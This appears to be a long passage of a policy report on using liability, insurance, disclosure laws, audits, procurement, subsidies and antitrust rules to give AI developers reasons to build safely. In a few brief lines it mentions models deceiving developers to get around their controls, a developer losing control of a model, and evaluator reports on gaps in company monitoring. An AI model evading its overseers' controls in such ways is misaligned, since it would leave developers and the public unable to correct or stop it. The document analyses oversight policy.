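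These policies may do more good through the tests that come with them. Before agreeing to cover an AI system, insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely it is to make errors, which gives the customer an informal audit. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers areas such as security, safety and reliability, and businesses can use certification under it to help them get insurance.

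There is little public evidence yet that safer AI companies pay lower premiums. Insurers and brokers say the price of insurance could push developers and users to adopt safeguards, but they also profit from selling it. A convincing test would compare similar firms with and without a particular safeguard to see whether those with it pay lower premiums and have fewer accidents.

Insurance could also make executives more cautious. David Sacks, a member of the White House's new AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover executives' personal liability for a safety problem that someone had reported internally under the White House Accord. This would give executives a reason to act on reports, but also to discourage staff from writing them.

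### Sharing a loss that one firm can't pay

American nuclear operators face a similar problem, since a serious accident could cost far more than any one operator can pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator must buy insurance, currently about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion, the legal cap on the industry's liability. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than $150 billion, so even $16 billion could be far too little.

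Suppose five AI developers, each worth $10 billion, had to split the $50 billion loss from the earlier example equally. The developer taking the 1% risk would still face an expected loss of only $100 million a year, but so would each of the other four, bringing the total to the full $500 million. Like nuclear operators, the other four would then have a reason to inspect the one taking the risk. However, an actual accident would bankrupt all five, so a workable pool would need richer members or a lower limit on liability.

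Weil thinks nuclear liability, which is capped, is a poor model for AI. The cap leaves the public to bear the largest losses, which he considers acceptable only if compensation matters more than prevention. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers or private insurers to carry the whole risk.

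His objection to a cap is convincing, but removing the cap doesn't give developers the money to pay. A pool would at least make them responsible for more of the damage and give them a financial reason to care about one another's safety. Some industry officials instead want the US government to cover liabilities that insurers won't. If the government did this without charging developers for the risk or inspecting them, they would have even less reason to be careful.

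### The harms these tools reach

Lawsuits and insurance can be most effective against harms with a clear victim, a provable cause and damages that somebody can pay. The easiest case is a business that loses money because of a faulty AI agent. Chatbot users and their families can also sue, but they have more trouble proving that the chatbot caused the harm. Third parties face a further obstacle in the United States if courts decide that developers owe them no duty of care.

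Many victims of gradual or widespread harm will never have a realistic claim. Nobody can sue for their share of the damage that disinformation does to an election, and a person whose partner became more stubborn after talking to a flattering chatbot is unlikely to win compensation.

Liability also misses much of the harm developers do by racing. Weil imagines Meta releasing an open-weight model, Chinese developers learning from it, and OpenAI responding by rushing out a dangerous system. A court might make OpenAI pay for the resulting accident, but it wouldn't hold Meta responsible for the competitive pressure its release created. American plaintiffs also may not be able to collect from a Chinese developer unless the two countries agree to enforce each other's judgments.

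The threat of a lawsuit adds little to the losses a developer would suffer anyway in a catastrophe. Damages for near misses and compulsory insurance could make developers pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens, but legislators would probably have to introduce these measures.

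## Can laws, audits and government purchasing change the incentives?

Lawsuits usually begin after someone has been hurt, but a law or a government contract can set conditions before a developer releases a model. These conditions change a developer's behavior only if breaking them would cost the developer more than it would gain. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, a month's delay cost a racing developer about $5.5 billion. Developers risk losing much less under American laws on frontier models, and those laws don't limit how fast a developer may go.

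### Making developers disclose risks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

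New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers more models and threatens larger fines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (most capable models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
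| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The largest European fine would equal 11 days of revenue. New York's legislature voted for fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated both provisions out of the law.

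SB 53's fines are small, but the law now requires a developer to publish its reasons for dropping a commitment like Anthropic's promise to define its fourth safety level in advance. That makes it harder to abandon such a promise quietly, as Anthropic did.

But developers write these plans themselves. Suppose one promises to stop training if a particular test reveals a danger, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures". Only the first could clearly break its promise, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague.

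SB 53's definition of an incident also leaves gaps. Losing control of a model counts if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether a developer would have to report a similar attack could depend on how the state interprets the deception test.

The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce its risks, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers. That is weak evidence that it is reluctant to do so, because it has had the powers for only four months and must hear a developer's defence before imposing a fine. A more serious weakness is that the Act mainly covers models placed on the European market,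 but a developer could lose control of a model it had never sold.

A government could instead require a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model of everyday errors, such a rule increases spending on safety whether it applies to the developer or to the firms that deploy the AI. But a strict rule also reduces profits and might drive the developer out of the market. Regulators would also need a reliable way to measure safety, which researchers don't yet have for the worst risks.

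### Who checks the developers

Disclosure laws rely on what a developer notices and admits, so some states are adding audits. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. California's new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a process to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Audits need validation because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that finds too many faults. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India. Factories there had hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely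 pass a factory, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The same arrangement could make AI auditors more honest, but they would still have to work out what to measure. An inspector can check a chimney reading by taking a second one, but a model may pass every test and still behave badly in a situation nobody has tried. Auditors may then fall back on checking whether the company has the right documents.

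#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company made four commitments:

- to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems
- to give an internal team the power to check these controls and fix problems
- to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls
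- to have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way to test models. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits and make the same public claim.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" for their board committees to meet by the end of January. These dates will at least make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises.

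In Gan's model, audits alone can reduce the danger without ending the race, because each developer still gains as much by speeding up.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator who is there every week can see how staff respond to an alert at night, which an annual audit might miss. METR and Redwood Research's October report on weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring showed how useful such access can be.

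METR also published a report on Anthropic in autumn 2026, with some passages redacted. A company has good reason to keep some details secret, because an attacker could exploit a published gap in its monitoring. But readers can't tell whether a company removed a passage for security or to avoid embarrassment. It would help if the evaluator always saw the full text and could say publicly whether the missing passages changed its conclusions.

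The evaluators also depend on the company for access. If one publishes a damaging report, the company might not invite it back and could choose a friendlier replacement. A law could give evaluators a right of access and let a regulator decide what stays secret.

#### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. A government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and require every developer to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find the cheapest and most effective ways of meeting the target, and the government would take away the licence of any that failed.

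This would let a government use expertise it can't easily hire. It could also reward good results instead of paperwork, at least where accidents are frequent and officials can count them. If a catastrophe has never happened, a lax regulator's record would look as good as a strict one's, and the lax regulator would probably charge less and attract more developers. Clark is also a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would be choosing a regulator.

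An early version of California's SB 813 resembled this proposal. It would have given developers certified by a private body a defence against some lawsuits. This would have encouraged them to get certified, but if the certification standards were lax, the defence would have weakened the threat of liability without making models safer.

### Washington and the states

A state law can affect people far beyond the state, because a developer may find it easier to follow the same rules everywhere. The Cato Institute objects that a California or New York law could in effect become a federal regulation. The Trump administration and much of the technology industry want to prevent this.

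Opponents of state AI laws have had trouble blocking them through Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband funding. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor a federal agency has the power to cancel state laws.

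Federal pressure can lead a state to change its AI law even without a court ruling. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's criticism that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

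Utah's frontier AI bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent, but it failed after the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "unfixable". Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The result doesn't show that voters chose him because of AI, but opposing the White House on the issue did not stop him from winning.

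#### After the elections

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The original version would have stopped states from placing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are mainly what state laws on frontier AI address.

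After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan proposed that the federal law set a minimum. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could still require a report within 72 hours, but no state could allow 30 days. Deciding which law is stricter would be harder if a state required better audits than the federal law but gave employees less protection.

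*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. This is one of the few proposals aimed at what developers do before they sell anything. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Even a united Democratic Party couldn't pass the bill over a presidential veto. Lau and colleagues put its majorities at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so with 56 seats Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators to join them. The administration has also continued to organise its legal campaign. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force that takes over from an earlier AI task force and coordinates the department's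 civil lawsuits over AI (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

A single national rule has advantages. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said conflicting state laws could be especially expensive for small businesses. Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks but opposed a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His concern is reasonable if Congress blocks state laws without first passing strong protections of its own.

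#### Rules that suit the largest companies

Large developers may support regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 1% of that revenue, but it would cost Anthropic less than 0.01% at its third-quarter rate. The revenue thresholds in California and New York protect small developers from most of this cost, but they may also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

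Companies can also weaken a rule while officials are still writing it. A draft presidential order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review new frontier models. The order Trump signed in June allowed 30 days, after industry figures including David Sacks objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The review is voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

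In August, officials met the largest AI companies to discuss how the government would test models, but kept the testing framework private. Smaller developers objected, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Some secrecy may be necessary, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass. But officials could publish which dangers they test for and the standard for passing without revealing the questions.

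### Using government contracts

A government can refuse to buy models from developers that don't meet its conditions. Suppose federal agencies bring a developer $300 million a year in profit and will renew their contracts only if it pays $20 million for an independent audit. The developer then has a strong reason to pay, and its other customers benefit from the audit if they use the same model.

In 1964, two years before the federal car safety law, the US Congress told the agency that bought government vehicles to set safety requirements for them. Carmakers began to fit some of the required features to cars they sold to the public, and the first national standards drew on the same requirements.

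Purchasing rules for AI have so far had aims other than safety. An order Trump signed in July 2025 requires language models sold to the federal government to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* explains that developers will have to adjust their models' guardrails to comply. The order shows how easily a government can put conditions on its purchases, but it doesn't require tests for dangerous abilities.

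A government can also use its contracts to ask for fewer safeguards, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A developer may sell the government a special version of its model and leave the public version unchanged.

Hospitals, banks and insurers could also set conditions for the AI they buy. If a few of the largest buyers asked for the same audit, a developer would have to pass it only once. Buyers would probably ask for protection against bad advice and stolen data before protection against an epidemic, so purchasing works best for harms that the buyer would suffer.

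### Paying for safety and taxing computing power

Subsidies can help when a safeguard is worth more to society than to its developer. In the earlier example of ten travel agencies, a grant of slightly more than $1,000 would have made the extra safety training worthwhile for the developer. But a government may pay for work the company would have done anyway, or for product improvements it has relabelled as safety work.

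Publicly funded research avoids part of this problem if the results are open to every developer. In Gan's model, when every developer uses a better method, racing cancels only some of the benefit.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study subsidies and the price of computing power. In their model, each developer divides its spending between safety, which makes a disaster less likely, and performance, which helps it beat its rivals.

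Among similar developers, raising the price of computing power, for example through a tax, makes AI safer only if performance grows faster than safety as developers use more computing. Suppose ten times as much computing would increase performance tenfold but safety only threefold. Halving each developer's computing would then cut performance by 50% and safety by about 28%, even if developers divided their spending as before. If safety grew faster than performance, the same tax would reduce safety more than performance. Nobody has measured these growth rates well enough to choose the right tax for frontier AI.

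Choosing which developer to subsidise is also difficult. Jensen and colleagues find that helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually reduces the danger, but helping one that is only slightly more careful often increases it. A government that subsidised the company with the best safety reputation could therefore make the race more dangerous.

### Letting competitors agree to slow down

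Developers that agree to limit how fast they develop AI risk breaking competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to give customers less. The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development.

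American law already allows some cooperation among developers. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of treating them as automatically illegal. The department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Customers could still sue, so developers would be safer with an exemption from Congress.

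An exemption should cover agreements on research speed and safety but not on prices. If three developers agreed to wait six months before training a more capable model, customers would lose six months of progress but face less danger. If the developers also agreed to double their prices, customers would pay more without being any safer.

Permission to make an agreement would not ensure that developers kept it. If a month's head start is worth $5.5 billion, as in Gan's example, the penalty for taking one would have to be about that large, or $11 billion if a cheater had only a 50% chance of being caught. Each developer could deposit the money with a court or regulator before the agreement began. A government could instead impose the limit itself, which would also cover companies that refused to sign.

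In July 2026 lawmakers from both parties proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Such an order could stop a dangerous system that officials already knew about. The power would do less to prevent developers from racing to build the next one, unless they expected officials to use it.

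### China and open-weight models

Opponents of limiting the speed of AI development argue that American developers would slow down while Chinese ones caught up. This objection is strong against a long pause in one country but weak against a week-long audit. American developers may also be able to stay ahead despite a short delay. If they were eight months ahead, a rule that delayed them by three months would leave them five months ahead.

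The United States can try to protect that lead by restricting sales of advanced chips. Licensing records released in November showed that officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped by May, according to Lau and colleagues. On 16 November the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

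Chip controls could give American developers a larger lead over China, which they could use to be more careful or to race one another. The controls may also make China less willing to cooperate. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents. The channel might prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

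A limit on both countries would need inspections, because either could gain by secretly speeding up. Inspectors could look for large numbers of chips and unusual electricity use, which are harder to hide than software. They would have more trouble telling what the chips were doing, so both governments would probably have to let them into their data centres.

A law that restricts only closed models gives temporary protection, because the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Suppose it makes every closed model refuse to help with a new kind of cyberattack. If an equally capable open-weight model appears six months later, the protection lasts six months. That may be long enough to repair the software an attacker would target, but in the case of a biological attack, it is probably too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

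A law can require tests before a developer releases an open-weight model, but it can't recall the copies afterwards. The EU AI Act therefore applies its rules for the most capable models to open ones too. Limiting how fast closed models advance might also slow open-weight developers, since some of them train their models on the answers of stronger ones, but it would not stop them from catching up.

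### Whose support each measure needs

Some of these measures need only a few willing people. A president can change what the federal government buys, and a handful of managers can let evaluators into their company. Justice Department officials can say they don't intend to challenge a safety agreement. The European Commission can use its existing powers without waiting for another election. Large buyers can insist on an audit even if most of their customers have never heard of AI alignment.

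State laws need more support, but far less than a national law. A majority in one state's legislature and a willing governor can change what a developer publishes everywhere. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that many states had gone ahead despite Trump's warning. A federal limit on the speed of AI development would probably need broad and lasting public support, because it would visibly burden powerful companies and people waiting for better models. An enforceable agreement with China would need support from both governments.

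Measures that depend on a few people are also easier to reverse. An official can introduce a safety rule even if few voters care about it, but if nobody else cares, a company that dislikes the rule only has to persuade that official. In January 2025, Trump abolished his predecessor's system for reviewing AI models, and he introduced a voluntary version 17 months later. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by the head of Nvidia, his administration agreed to let the company sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers.
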